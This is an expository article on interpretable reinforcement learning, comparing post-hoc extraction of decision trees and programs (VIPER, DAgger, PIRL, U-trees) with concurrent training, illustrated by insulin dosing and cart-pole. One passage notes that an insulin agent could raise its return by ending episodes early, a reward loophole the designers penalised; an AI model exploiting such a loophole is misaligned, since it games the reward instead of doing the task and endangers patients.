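# Training interpretable surrogate models during reinforcement learning rather than after convergence

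## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its best-known results in Go, video games and robotics come from agents that store what they have learned in a deep neural network. Such a network may hold thousands or millions of numbers, which nobody can read as instructions. Engineers who want a readable controller usually train the network first and then fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the finished agent. It is less settled whether they can fit the simple model earlier, while the agent is still learning. This question matters most where a bad action does harm.

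### Reinforcement learning through the example of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to decide many times a day how much to take. Too little insulin leads to chronic complications, while too much lowers glucose quickly and can cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas automates part of this work by connecting a glucose sensor and an insulin pump to a control algorithm. Commercial algorithms rely on prediction and feedback. According to *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tandem's Control-IQ forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts delivery accordingly, while CamAPS FX recalculates the infusion every 8 to 12 minutes. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and Shi, 2026) notes that many patients still miss their targets with such systems. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement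 learning, so far mostly in simulation.

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained insulin-dosing agents for 30 simulated patients, and their set-up illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the information the agent has when it decides. Here it is 96 numbers, the glucose readings and insulin doses from the past four hours at five-minute intervals. The *action* is the size of the next dose. The *dynamics* of the simulated body determine how a state and an action lead to the next state. The agent then receives a new reading and a *reward*, a number that rates the result. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a risk score. The score treats 70 milligrams per decilitre, the bottom of the healthy range, as equal in risk to 280, which is 100 above the top of the range, because low glucose does damage quickly.

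A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action; "controller" is the engineering word for the same thing. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects, usually with a discount on later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ was 0.99 in the insulin study, so a reward 100 steps (a little over eight hours) away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

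Agents also estimate how good a situation is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that policy π can expect from state s. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on, so it allows a comparison between two units of insulin now and none, given the same four hours of readings. One family of algorithms learns Q and picks the action with the highest value. Its basic update, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, mixes the old estimate with a newer one:

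$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\bigr)$$

Here s′ is the next state, b is any action available there, and the learning rate α sets how much weight the newer estimate gets. This estimate, in the large brackets, includes the reward r the agent has just received. Policy-gradient algorithms directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return.

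Neither kind of algorithm needs a record of good doses to start learning. The agent produces its own data by *exploration*, trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Training ideally runs until *convergence*, the point after which the policy no longer changes significantly.

### What a readable model looks like

A *surrogate* is a simple, readable model that stands in for a complex one. A surrogate for the dosing policy would map glucose readings to doses. Engineers can also fit surrogates to the value function, to show how the agent rates a situation; to the reward, to show what earns it; or to the dynamics, to show how the patient's body will respond. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that a fully intelligible system needs readable inputs and readable models of the environment as well as a readable policy. Saulières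 uses "surrogate" more narrowly, for a second model that imitates an opaque first one, and calls a readable policy that the agent learns directly "inherently understandable". The question of timing applies to both kinds.

The usual toy problem is cart-pole. A cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state has four features: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The evolutionary search in *BASIL* (2025) found a complete controller consisting of one rule, which fits in a tree with two tests:

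```
Is the pole angle above -0.02?
├─ no:  push left
└─ yes: Is the pole's angular velocity above -0.30?
        ├─ no:  push left
        └─ yes: push right
```

Positive numbers mean that the pole leans or swings to the right. Suppose it leans right by 0.01 but swings left at 0.5. The answer to the upper test is yes and the answer to the lower one is no, so the cart moves left, the direction in which the pole is about to fall. Anyone can work out the action for any other state in the same way. The rule earned the maximum of 500 points in test episodes, while the neural network that *BASIL* compares it with has over 30,000 parameters. The tree also shows that the controller treats left and right differently, which can't be seen from the score. When the pole is upright and motionless, the controller pushes the cart to the right. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine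 Learning*, noticed a similar asymmetry in another learned cart-pole tree and noted that many reasonable policies for the problem have it.

A decision tree is readable only if it is small. Glanois and colleagues call a model *simulatable* if a person can work through its calculation, and point out that a very deep tree is not simulatable, while a network with a few hidden units may be. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) let their trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves and found that the cart-pole tree became much larger than the task required. The last step of one pruning run cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance.

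### Fidelity and return

Many methods fit the simple model, the *student*, to the outputs of a *teacher*, usually a neural network. This is called *distillation*. The student's *fidelity* is how often or how closely its actions match the teacher's. Its *return* is the reward it earns when it acts on its own. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for continuous actions, measures fidelity by the student's error against the teacher's actions and return by the ratio of the student's reward to the teacher's.

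A surrogate can agree with the original network on most states and still earn a much lower return. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, distilled trained cart-pole networks into ordered lists of if-then rules. A list of nine rules agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states, but its return was about 210, compared with about 490 for the networks. Its coarse thresholds caused small errors that built up over a long episode. With roughly 34 rules, the return rose to 473.

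Garrido-Merchán also derives how disagreement turns into lost return. Let ε be the share of the teacher's (discounted) time that falls on states where the student would act differently, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can bring. The student then loses at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ at 0.99, this limit exceeds the entire possible range of returns once ε passes 1%, so for a student with 90% fidelity it guarantees nothing. The exact loss is more informative:

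$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,A(s)$$

Here J is the expected return, D is the set of states where the teacher and student disagree, d(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in s, and A(s) is what the student would gain by taking the teacher's action at s and then following its own policy. A plain fidelity score counts every disagreement equally, even though a disagreement barely lowers the return where either push works and lowers it a lot where the pole is about to fall.

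Low fidelity can also be harmless. In DoorKey, a puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, Garrido-Merchán's rule list matched the teacher on about 91% of states, while the best decision trees matched it on about 99%. Their returns were nearly equal (0.95 and 0.97).

The more important measure depends on the surrogate's job. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists three jobs: controller, safety monitor and explanation layer. If the tree sets the patient's dose, its own return matters more. If a network sets the dose and the tree explains it, fidelity matters more, because a tree with high return but low fidelity would mislead the doctor who reads it.

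### Four meanings of "online"

Papers on readable policies often describe a method as "online", and the word covers at least four situations.

| What happens | In the insulin example |
|---|---|
| The surrogate learns while the agent is still training | A tree follows the dosing agent through its simulated practice |
| The surrogate learns from a stream of data, but a finished agent produces the stream | A tree takes in each dose that an unchanging pump algorithm gives |
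| The readable model itself acts in the environment as it learns | The tree chooses the doses, and its thresholds shift with the results |
| The controller goes on learning after deployment | The pump keeps revising its policy for the person who wears it |

The question covers both a surrogate that learns alongside an agent still in training and a readable model that itself acts as it learns. Both are *concurrent training*, because the readable model is fitted while the agent learns. Fitting it afterwards is *post-hoc extraction*. Streamed data from a finished agent may need an algorithm that updates step by step, but this is still post-hoc extraction because the agent's behaviour no longer changes.

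As the policy improves during training, the agent visits different states, so the data the model learns from change. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as the main obstacle to using trees in reinforcement learning. A standard tree algorithm builds a fixed tree from one batch of data and cannot slightly adjust all its tests after each new experience. It could rebuild the tree from scratch for every batch, but Silva and colleagues consider this inefficient at realistic scale, with no guarantee of convergence.

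Learning after deployment concerns regulators as well as engineers. It is also easy to confuse with simpler kinds of adjustment. In *Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025), an agent resets 27 parameters of a rule-based insulin controller at every time step. These changes don't show that the agent is still learning, because an agent with a fixed policy could make them too.

### Why the timing matters where actions can do harm

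Exploration with insulin means giving doses whose effects the agent has not yet learned. Fox and colleagues first tried an algorithm that chooses from a fixed menu of doses. They found it impractical because a menu that covers a whole day's needs also exposes the patient to large doses at the wrong moment. In their final design, half of the network's output range maps to no insulin. When they removed that half for one simulated child, catastrophic failures, in which glucose falls below 5 milligrams per decilitre, rose from 0% to 6.6% of test runs. A tree extracted after training cannot prevent such harm while the agent is still exploring.

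Extracting a surrogate after convergence also doesn't show how the agent's policy changed during training. Fox and colleagues trained each agent for 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, about 16 years in total. Performance rose on average but fell sharply at several points, and the last round's policy was not reliably good. When they used that policy, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. Choosing the round with the lowest risk on separate validation data reduced this to nearly a fifth. The rate fell to 0.07% only when they first excluded every round in which validation glucose had dropped below 30, then chose from the rest. A tree extracted from such an agent describes the policy from one round, so an engineer cannot use it to tell what changed between a safe round and a dangerous one.

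The reward can also mislead an agent. Because the risk-based reward was always negative, an agent could improve its return by ending the episode early, and episodes ended when glucose reached extreme levels. Fox and colleagues foresaw this and added a penalty of 100,000, which on six patients cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%. When designers don't foresee such a flaw, a readable policy might reveal it during training. Rudin and colleagues suggest that people who understand what an agent is choosing could remove harmful actions from its search. This would help only if they understood the agent's choices before the search ended.

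This argument has limits. Exploration in a simulator hurts nobody, and diabetes, unlike most medical problems, has credible simulators. The argument is stronger for problems without one, or when an agent trained in simulation goes on to adapt to a real patient. Offline reinforcement learning also avoids harmful exploration, because it learns from recorded data without acting, and Khamesian and colleagues' results favour a conservative version of it. A readable policy also doesn't protect anyone by itself. An insulin agent acts every five minutes, far more often than a doctor could inspect it, and the next update may change the policy the doctor has just read.

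### Interpretable reinforcement learning as a grand challenge

Rudin and colleagues listed interpretable reinforcement learning last among ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning, and introduced it with the example of type 1 diabetes. They considered it harder than making an interpretable classifier because an agent has to collect its own data instead of getting it all at once, rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, and each action affects which states come next. In 2021 they knew of no general method that both performed well and made a deep agent's actions transparent.

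Rudin and colleagues asked which constraints on a policy would make it both accurate and readable, whether researchers could simplify the state space, and under what assumptions a readable policy as good as the black box exists. One of their examples shows why the last question is hard to answer. An earlier method used a neural network to guide a search for policies written as short programs, and the resulting programs performed somewhat worse than the network. The imitation may have been at fault, or there may have been no good short program to find. Rudin and colleagues wanted a simple test that would determine whether a good readable policy exists before anyone began the search. Supervised learning has a rough one: if many different algorithms reach similar accuracy on a dataset, a simple model of similar accuracy probably exists. Reinforcement learning had no such test, and *Towards a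 Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) still listed the existence of readable solutions among the field's open questions.

So far, papers have answered this question one task at a time. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) studies mazes and defines a readable policy as a shallow decision tree. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tree method did better than the neural networks in 4 of 17 environments. Finding a good tree for a task proves that one exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none does, particularly when the search consisted of copying a network. On cart-pole, nine rules copied from a network scored 210 points, while the single rule in *BASIL*, learned without a teacher, scored 500.

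Garrido-Merchán's analysis helps to explain the gap. Suppose a network switches between actions along a slanted boundary that depends on several features together, but the student can test only one feature at a time. If the student divides each of d features into B intervals, its error can shrink in proportion to 1/B, but the number of cells along the boundary grows as $B^{d-1}$. With eight features, halving the error multiplies those cells by 128. The student needs these cells to copy that particular boundary, which a different policy with an equally good return may not have. The student's size also depends on what it can test. In DoorKey, rules about relations, such as whether the agent faces the door and carries the key, gave controllers with a median of nine rules. Trees that tested grid coordinates had medians of 359 and 387 leaves and earned no reward on grids of another size.

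A readable model that takes part in learning could in principle steer learning towards a policy with a short description, which a copy of a finished network cannot do. Kohler and colleagues report that directly optimised policies tend to be simpler than imitated ones, but that the direct methods are unstable and have little theory behind them. Glanois and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to solve the task while keeping the policy readable, two aims that conflict more as problems grow. Most of the fully readable policies they surveyed had been learned directly only on toy problems.

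## The usual order: train a neural agent, then extract a simple controller

Post-hoc extraction avoids this conflict because the network that learns the task does not have to be readable. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced one such method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), and later papers still use it as a reference point. They cared more about proving how a controller behaves than about explaining it. An algorithm can check every path through a decision tree to prove, for example, that a controller keeps the pole up. The same check on a neural network is usually very slow and often infeasible.

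### Why the student has to make its own mistakes

The simplest way to copy a controller, called behaviour cloning, is to record what it does and fit a tree to the recording. This works poorly when small errors change what happens next. A good cart-pole network keeps the pole almost vertical, so its recordings contain few badly tilted poles. Eventually the tree pushes the wrong way and the pole tilts further than it ever did under the network, so the tree has to act in states for which it has no examples.

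In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) give a limit similar to Garrido-Merchán's on how much worse the student can do than the teacher, but for episodes of T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. If the student errs on a share ε of the teacher's states, its total cost can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 400, which is again more than the largest possible loss, here 200.

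DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with this by letting the student control the system while the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The student then trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones. Apart from a remainder that hardly grows with T, the bound becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states the students reached and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over afterwards. If a wrong action loses at most 2, an error rate of 1% now allows a loss of only 4. But in cart-pole a single wrong push at a bad moment can end the episode, which makes u about as large as T and the bound no better than before.

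### VIPER step by step

VIPER follows DAgger but also uses the teacher's estimates of what each mistake would cost. It needs a finished network and that network's Q-values, and runs as follows:

1. Let the network control the system for a few episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network takes there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from all earlier rounds.
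4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time.
6. Let the new tree control the system for the next few episodes, and go back to step 2.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best one.

The weight of a state is the difference between its value and the value of the worst action available there:

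$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the network expects returns of about 100 after either push in one state, with a difference of about 1 between them, while in another state it expects 100 after pushing left and 20 after pushing right. The first state's weight is about 1 and the second's is 80. If both states are equally common in the collection, the second appears about 80 times as often in the training set, so misclassifying it adds much more to CART's training error. Networks trained with policy gradients may have no Q-values, so for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action.

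The factor u drops out of the bound because the error measure now accounts for how harmful each mistake is. But the proof does not cover decision trees, because it requires a learning algorithm with guarantees that no tree algorithm has. Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic. A later tree may therefore be worse than an earlier one, and step 7 protects against that.

### What the extracted trees achieved

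Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle in place of the screen image. The teacher was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q, and it won every point, for a score of 21. After 80 rounds of 10 episodes, VIPER produced a tree that also scored 21. Plain DAgger needed much larger trees for the same scores:

| Score in Pong | Smallest VIPER tree | Smallest DAgger tree |
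|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests. An algorithm can check it quickly, but nobody could work through it by hand. A single test was enough for a perfect score on a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move to the right. A tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189 but had 9,757 nodes. Some of this size may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

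Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a neural network trained on a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall. The tree scored the maximum of 250 in all 50 test games, but a theorem prover found a starting position from which it would lose. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The network did not fail from that position, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Because the controller was a tree, Bastani and colleagues could find the region where it chose a bad action and correct it by adding one test at the top of the tree. The prover then confirmed that the repaired controller never loses. Each check by the prover took less than five seconds.

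### Programs instead of trees

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL; Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracts short programs instead of decision trees. Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, while these programs can also do arithmetic on recent sensor readings. An engineer first writes a *sketch*, a template for the kind of program allowed. For the car-racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed if-then rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard industrial formula that combines the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

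One resulting program sets the car's acceleration on the Aalborg track using only two of its 29 sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise.

The search starts with a trained network and generates a pool of programs that behave like it. It runs these programs in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest reward. In each later round, the current program drives a lap, and the search records the action the network would have taken at every point. The search then tries programs with a similar structure, preferring short ones, and tunes their numerical parameters to match the network's actions as closely as possible. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

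Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of this procedure removed:

| Controller | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program, no teacher | 2:07 | No completed lap |
| Program, labels only on the network's own laps | No completed lap | No completed lap |

The last row shows the problem that DAgger addresses, which is that such a program had no examples to follow once it strayed slightly from the network's path. Even with the full method, the average reward per step fell from 71 to 55 on the harder track. On cart-pole, the better of two versions scored 183 out of 200, below both the network's 198 and the 195 that counts as solving the task.

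The programs did have one apparent advantage. They completed laps on four tracks they had never seen, while the networks crashed on all four. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, and trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the first training track, and 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg. But of the networks that finished their training track, between 69% and 100% also finished each unseen track. So the programs probably succeeded on new tracks largely because they drove cautiously, which a network can also learn to do.

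### Learning from a stream, but from a finished agent

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) call their algorithm "on-line" in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, and the algorithm does update its tree as data arrive. A U-tree uses yes/no tests to divide the states into regions and estimates Q in each region. Liu and colleagues put a linear formula in every leaf and grow a separate tree for each action.

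The data come from a trained deep Q-network as it plays. At each step the algorithm receives the state, the action and the network's Q-value for that action. Once it has a batch, it sends each example down the tree to a leaf and adjusts the leaf's formula by gradient descent. If the formula is no longer improving enough, the algorithm looks for a test that divides the leaf's examples so that Q-values within each group are similar. Each new leaf starts with a copy of its parent's formula, and the algorithm then adjusts each copy separately.

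The states in the data stream change over time, as they would for a learning agent, because the share of random actions falls from 100% to zero. But the network that supplies the Q-values stays the same throughout, so this is post-hoc extraction.

After 30,000 steps, the cart-pole trees scored 148 on average, against 176 for the network. The trees had about 416 leaves in total, each with its own formula, so they are hardly readable as a whole. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes, the trees scored 103 and the network 123. Liu and colleagues also trained an older kind of U-tree on the tasks without a teacher. It scored 21 on cart-pole and 79 on Flappy Bird.

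In a second set-up, Liu and colleagues kept the states and actions from the network's entire training history and used the finished network to compute their Q-values. An ordinary CART tree fitted to this history scored 101 on cart-pole. It often chose badly at critical moments, such as when the pole was tilting quickly. They attribute this to the early part of the history, when the agent was still making many poor choices. A tree that fits the whole history equally well uses much of its capacity on situations that a good controller rarely meets.

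This would be a serious problem for any surrogate that learns throughout training, but the evidence for it is limited. When Liu and colleagues gave their algorithm the training history instead of the stream, its cart-pole score fell only from 148 to 146, and its Flappy Bird score from 103 to 98. The choice of tree algorithm mattered much more than the early data. Processing the history in order may have helped their algorithm, because the latest examples then have the most influence.

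### The same order in recent work

Researchers still commonly train the network first. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trains agents on two Atari games and a simple physics task, runs each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, and fits decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the recorded states and actions. The trees generally did better than either kind of regression. Before the fitting, a neural network reduces each game screen to 16 numbers, so a reader has to work out what those numbers mean to understand the trees for the Atari games.

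In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) extract a linear policy from a trained expert. They point out that DAgger, VIPER and PIRL all need an expert they can keep querying, and design their method to work from a fixed set of recordings instead. It seeks a policy with action probabilities close to the expert's, giving more weight to decisions that affect the return. In financial trading, their motivating example, whether the trader buys makes little difference on most days, so the linear policy mainly has to match the expert at the few moments when prices move sharply.

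In a student project by Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, extraction made the control jerkier, which the return does not measure. They trained a network to balance a pole with continuously adjustable force and then fitted a tree of depth 7. While recording the network, they added random noise to its actions to get examples of near-failures. They also gave the tree an extra feature that combines the pole's angle and angular velocity, so that a single test could draw a slanted boundary. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But because a tree has a limited number of outputs, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right where the network had made small, smooth corrections. On a real machine this would cause wear. Al-Tamari and Kadour also claim to have shown that the controller is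 stable, but their figures conflict, since they report swings of about 0.5 radians in each direction and an episode ends when the pole passes 0.21.

### What a finished teacher provides

One advantage of waiting until training has finished is that the labels don't change. VIPER combines examples from every round, which makes sense only if the network would still choose the same action for a state from the first round, so the algorithm takes a fixed policy and fixed Q-values as input. If an insulin agent were still learning, the dataset could contain the same four hours of glucose readings twice, once labeled with a dose of two units and once with none, and CART would treat both labels as equally valid.

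A finished network can also label any number of states with the action it would take. In Pong, VIPER recorded 800 episodes and obtained a label for every state in them. Each label takes only a little computation, and nobody has to carry out the action. For example, an insulin network can output a dose for an unusual series of readings without any patient receiving it.

To reach unusual states, DAgger, VIPER and PIRL let the half-trained student control the system, so they depend on a simulator as much as reinforcement learning does. Extracting an insulin-dosing tree this way on a real patient would expose the patient to the mistakes of every early tree. Recorded data avoid this risk, but the evidence on how well they work is mixed. Verma and colleagues' programs could not finish a lap without labels for the states they reached in their own driving. By contrast, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and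 colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained small neural networks only on their teachers' play, with 5% random actions for variety, and most played about as well as the teachers. Li and colleagues see a drawback in letting the student act, because it may add states that the teacher would never meet, and these still affect the shape of the tree.

Finally, engineers have time to produce many candidates and choose among them. VIPER generated 80 trees for Pong in one run, and Bastani and colleagues repeated the process with different depth limits to find the smallest tree for each score. They could also change the teacher. They wanted a cart-pole controller with a proof of stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance, but neither the network nor its tree had this property. They switched to a teacher from classical control theory, extracted a new tree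 with a single test and a linear formula in each leaf, and proved that it was stable near the upright position.

### Why a large network seems to be needed first

If a small model can do the job in the end, it is natural to ask why it could not have learned the job itself. Rusu and colleagues' main experiment bears on this question. They took deep Q-networks that had learned ten Atari games, each with about 1.7 million parameters, and stopped their training. They then trained smaller networks to reproduce the teachers' choices:

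| Size of student | Average score relative to teacher |
|---|---|
| 4 times smaller | 108% |
| 15 times smaller | 102% |
| 27 times smaller | 84% |

Results for individual games differed widely from the averages. The student that was 15 times smaller scored 164% of its teacher's points in Seaquest but only 49% in Space Invaders. Even so, the final policies needed far fewer parameters than the networks that had learned them. Rusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks that learned the games directly did considerably worse.

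Their explanation is that learning a policy requires more capacity than storing one. During Q-learning, the same network has to represent a series of policies, from the earliest to the final one, and estimate the value of each action. The student only has to represent the final policy. Rusu and colleagues also suggest that a large network learns faster from rare successes. When an agent first finds a good sequence of moves, it has to revise its estimates quickly to take advantage of it, and a small network may be too slow. Both ideas are plausible, but Rusu and colleagues did not test either one separately.

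How well the students learned depended on what they copied, which fits this account. Students trained to copy the teacher's Q-values did badly in some games, reaching only 34% of the teacher's score in Breakout. Q-values are hard to reproduce precisely, and the choice between two actions often depends on a tiny difference in their values. Students trained to match a sharpened version of the teacher's preferences, which puts most of the weight on the best action, reached 95%. A student can evidently do without much of the value information that the teacher needs.

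Experiments with trees gave similar results. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER on cart-pole with an algorithm that refits a tree policy at every step of learning. After 200,000 episodes, the refitted tree had reached only 104 points out of 200. Liu and colleagues' directly trained U-trees and Verma and colleagues' search without a teacher also did badly. But in all three cases the direct method was a baseline in a paper that proposed something else. None of them shows that direct learning has to fail, and the method in *BASIL* found its perfect cart-pole rule without a teacher.

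Even if Rusu and colleagues are right, their argument applies only to the model that does the learning. A small student could still copy a large network that is still training, because the large network would keep exploring and estimating values. Rusu and colleagues tried this in a brief final experiment with neural students.

### How a perfect teacher can produce a bad student

Extraction has a weakness when the student is too simple to copy the teacher, and more data and better labels do not remove it.

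Suppose a controller receives two binary features and chooses "left", "right" or "stop". Left is correct if the features are equal, and right is correct if they differ. The reward is 1 for a correct move, −10 for a wrong move and 0 for stopping. All four feature combinations are equally likely, and each episode consists of one decision. The perfect teacher never stops and gets a reward of 1 in every episode.

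Now suppose the student may be a tree with only one test. Whichever feature it tests, each of its two leaves contains one state where left is correct and one where right is correct. A tree that imitates the teacher has to choose one of the two moves in each leaf, and will be wrong half the time. Its average return is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = -4.5$$

The best tree of this size stops in every state and earns 0. Imitation cannot produce it because the teacher never stops, so the label "stop" never appears in the data. The best tree has a fidelity of 0%, while the tree that loses 4.5 points per decision has a fidelity of 50%.

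VIPER's weights make no difference here. In every state the best action is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10, so all four weights are 11. The weights give CART the importance of each state, but not the information that stopping would be a much smaller mistake than moving the wrong way. Keeping the best of many trees does not help either when every candidate was trained on the same two labels.

The same problem arises in a corridor example that Bastani and colleagues use in their theoretical argument. The teacher starts in the middle and walks left to a side exit with a large reward. The far right end has a reward almost as large. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the exit, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees at nearly every step but earns almost the full amount. Comparing the reward lost through each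 policy's own actions correctly favors going right. However, VIPER's weights depend on the worst action in each state, and in this corridor an illegal move ends the episode with no reward. Every state on the teacher's path therefore gets the same weight, and a student that has to choose between the two policies learns to go left.

Li and colleagues criticise VIPER on these grounds and propose to score every action instead of only separating right from wrong. The score is the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of the teacher's action. In the example, the correct move has an advantage of 0, stopping has −1 and the wrong move has −11. Over the two states in a leaf, the advantages add up to −11 for left, −11 for right and −2 for stopping. The tree therefore stops and earns 0.

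This solves the example but not the general problem. Li and colleagues calculate advantages on states from the teacher's own episodes, which is accurate only if the student ends up in similar states. They acknowledge that their basic method works only for large trees, so for small ones they add a penalty α for each disagreement with the teacher. This partly brings back the original weakness. In the example, stopping now has a total loss of 2 + 2α per leaf and moving left has a loss of 11 + α, so the tree goes back to guessing once α exceeds 9.

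A larger tree would also solve the example, since three tests are enough to check both features and copy the teacher exactly. A single test of whether the two features are equal would work too, if the engineer had supplied it. The problem arises only when the surrogate's size or vocabulary prevents it from expressing the teacher's policy. Rajabpour and colleagues call this mismatch the representation gap. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the same criticism of VIPER, arguing that the extracted controller performs poorly if a tree cannot approximate the expert well. Engineers who insist on a tree small enough to read are the most likely to have this problem.

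Starting the extraction earlier would not by itself help. Partway through training, the teacher in the example might have learned that wrong moves are heavily penalized but not yet which moves are right, so it might stop everywhere. A tree that copied it then would score 0, the best possible for a tree of its size. As the teacher improved, its labels would change from stop to left and right, and a tree that kept following them would fall to −4.5 while the teacher rose to 1.

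## Learning a model of the system first, and building the controller on it

In the example with the three moves, an engineer could have found the best one-test tree by running every such tree and comparing their returns. This search needs no teacher, so it doesn't matter that the teacher never stops. But it needs many trials, mostly with bad controllers, and an engineer can't try thousands of bad controllers on a power plant or a patient. The engineer can instead fit a *world model* to recorded data and test the candidates in it. A world model predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action.

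### Learning from records that already exist

*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) presents such a method, developed at Siemens with gas and wind turbines in mind. Expert-designed controllers keep these machines stable from moment to moment. The higher-level settings are usually based on the experience of the people who maintain the machines, because the physics at that level is hard to write down. An agent could learn better settings by exploring, but it would start with arbitrary actions, which are too unsafe to allow. But data from normal operation often already exist.

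Their method therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, with records that each contain a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Any controller, even a random one, can produce these records as long as it explores enough. This can be hard on a turbine, since one that always runs at similar settings provides no data on the effects of other settings. Hein and colleagues generated the records for their two simpler test problems with random actions, which an operator would be unlikely to allow on a turbine.

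### How the search for a formula works

The controllers are short formulas that compute the action from the state. The search for them, a form of *genetic programming*, works like this:

1. Collect the records. For cart-pole there were 10,000 steps, or about four minutes of operation.
2. Train a separate neural network for each state variable to predict how much it changes in one step. Where the reward is not known as a formula, train a network to predict that too.
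3. Generate random formulas from state variables, constants and operations such as addition, division, comparison and if-then.
4. Let each formula control the learned model from a fixed set of starting states, and calculate its average return.
5. Build the next generation. For 45% of it, swap parts between pairs of successful formulas. Another 30% consists of new random formulas, and the rest of copies, simplified versions and versions with slightly changed constants.
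6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 1,000 generations, and keep the best formula found at each level of complexity.

The score in step 4 is

$$\tilde F(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\;\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, \tilde r_k(s,\pi)$$

Here S is the set of starting states, T is the number of simulated steps, and $\tilde r_k(s,\pi)$ is the reward the model predicts at step k when formula π acts from s. For cart-pole, the search scored 1,000 formulas per generation on 1,000 starting states for 100 steps each. Over 1,000 generations this comes to about 100 billion predicted steps, which would take almost 80 years on a real cart-pole.

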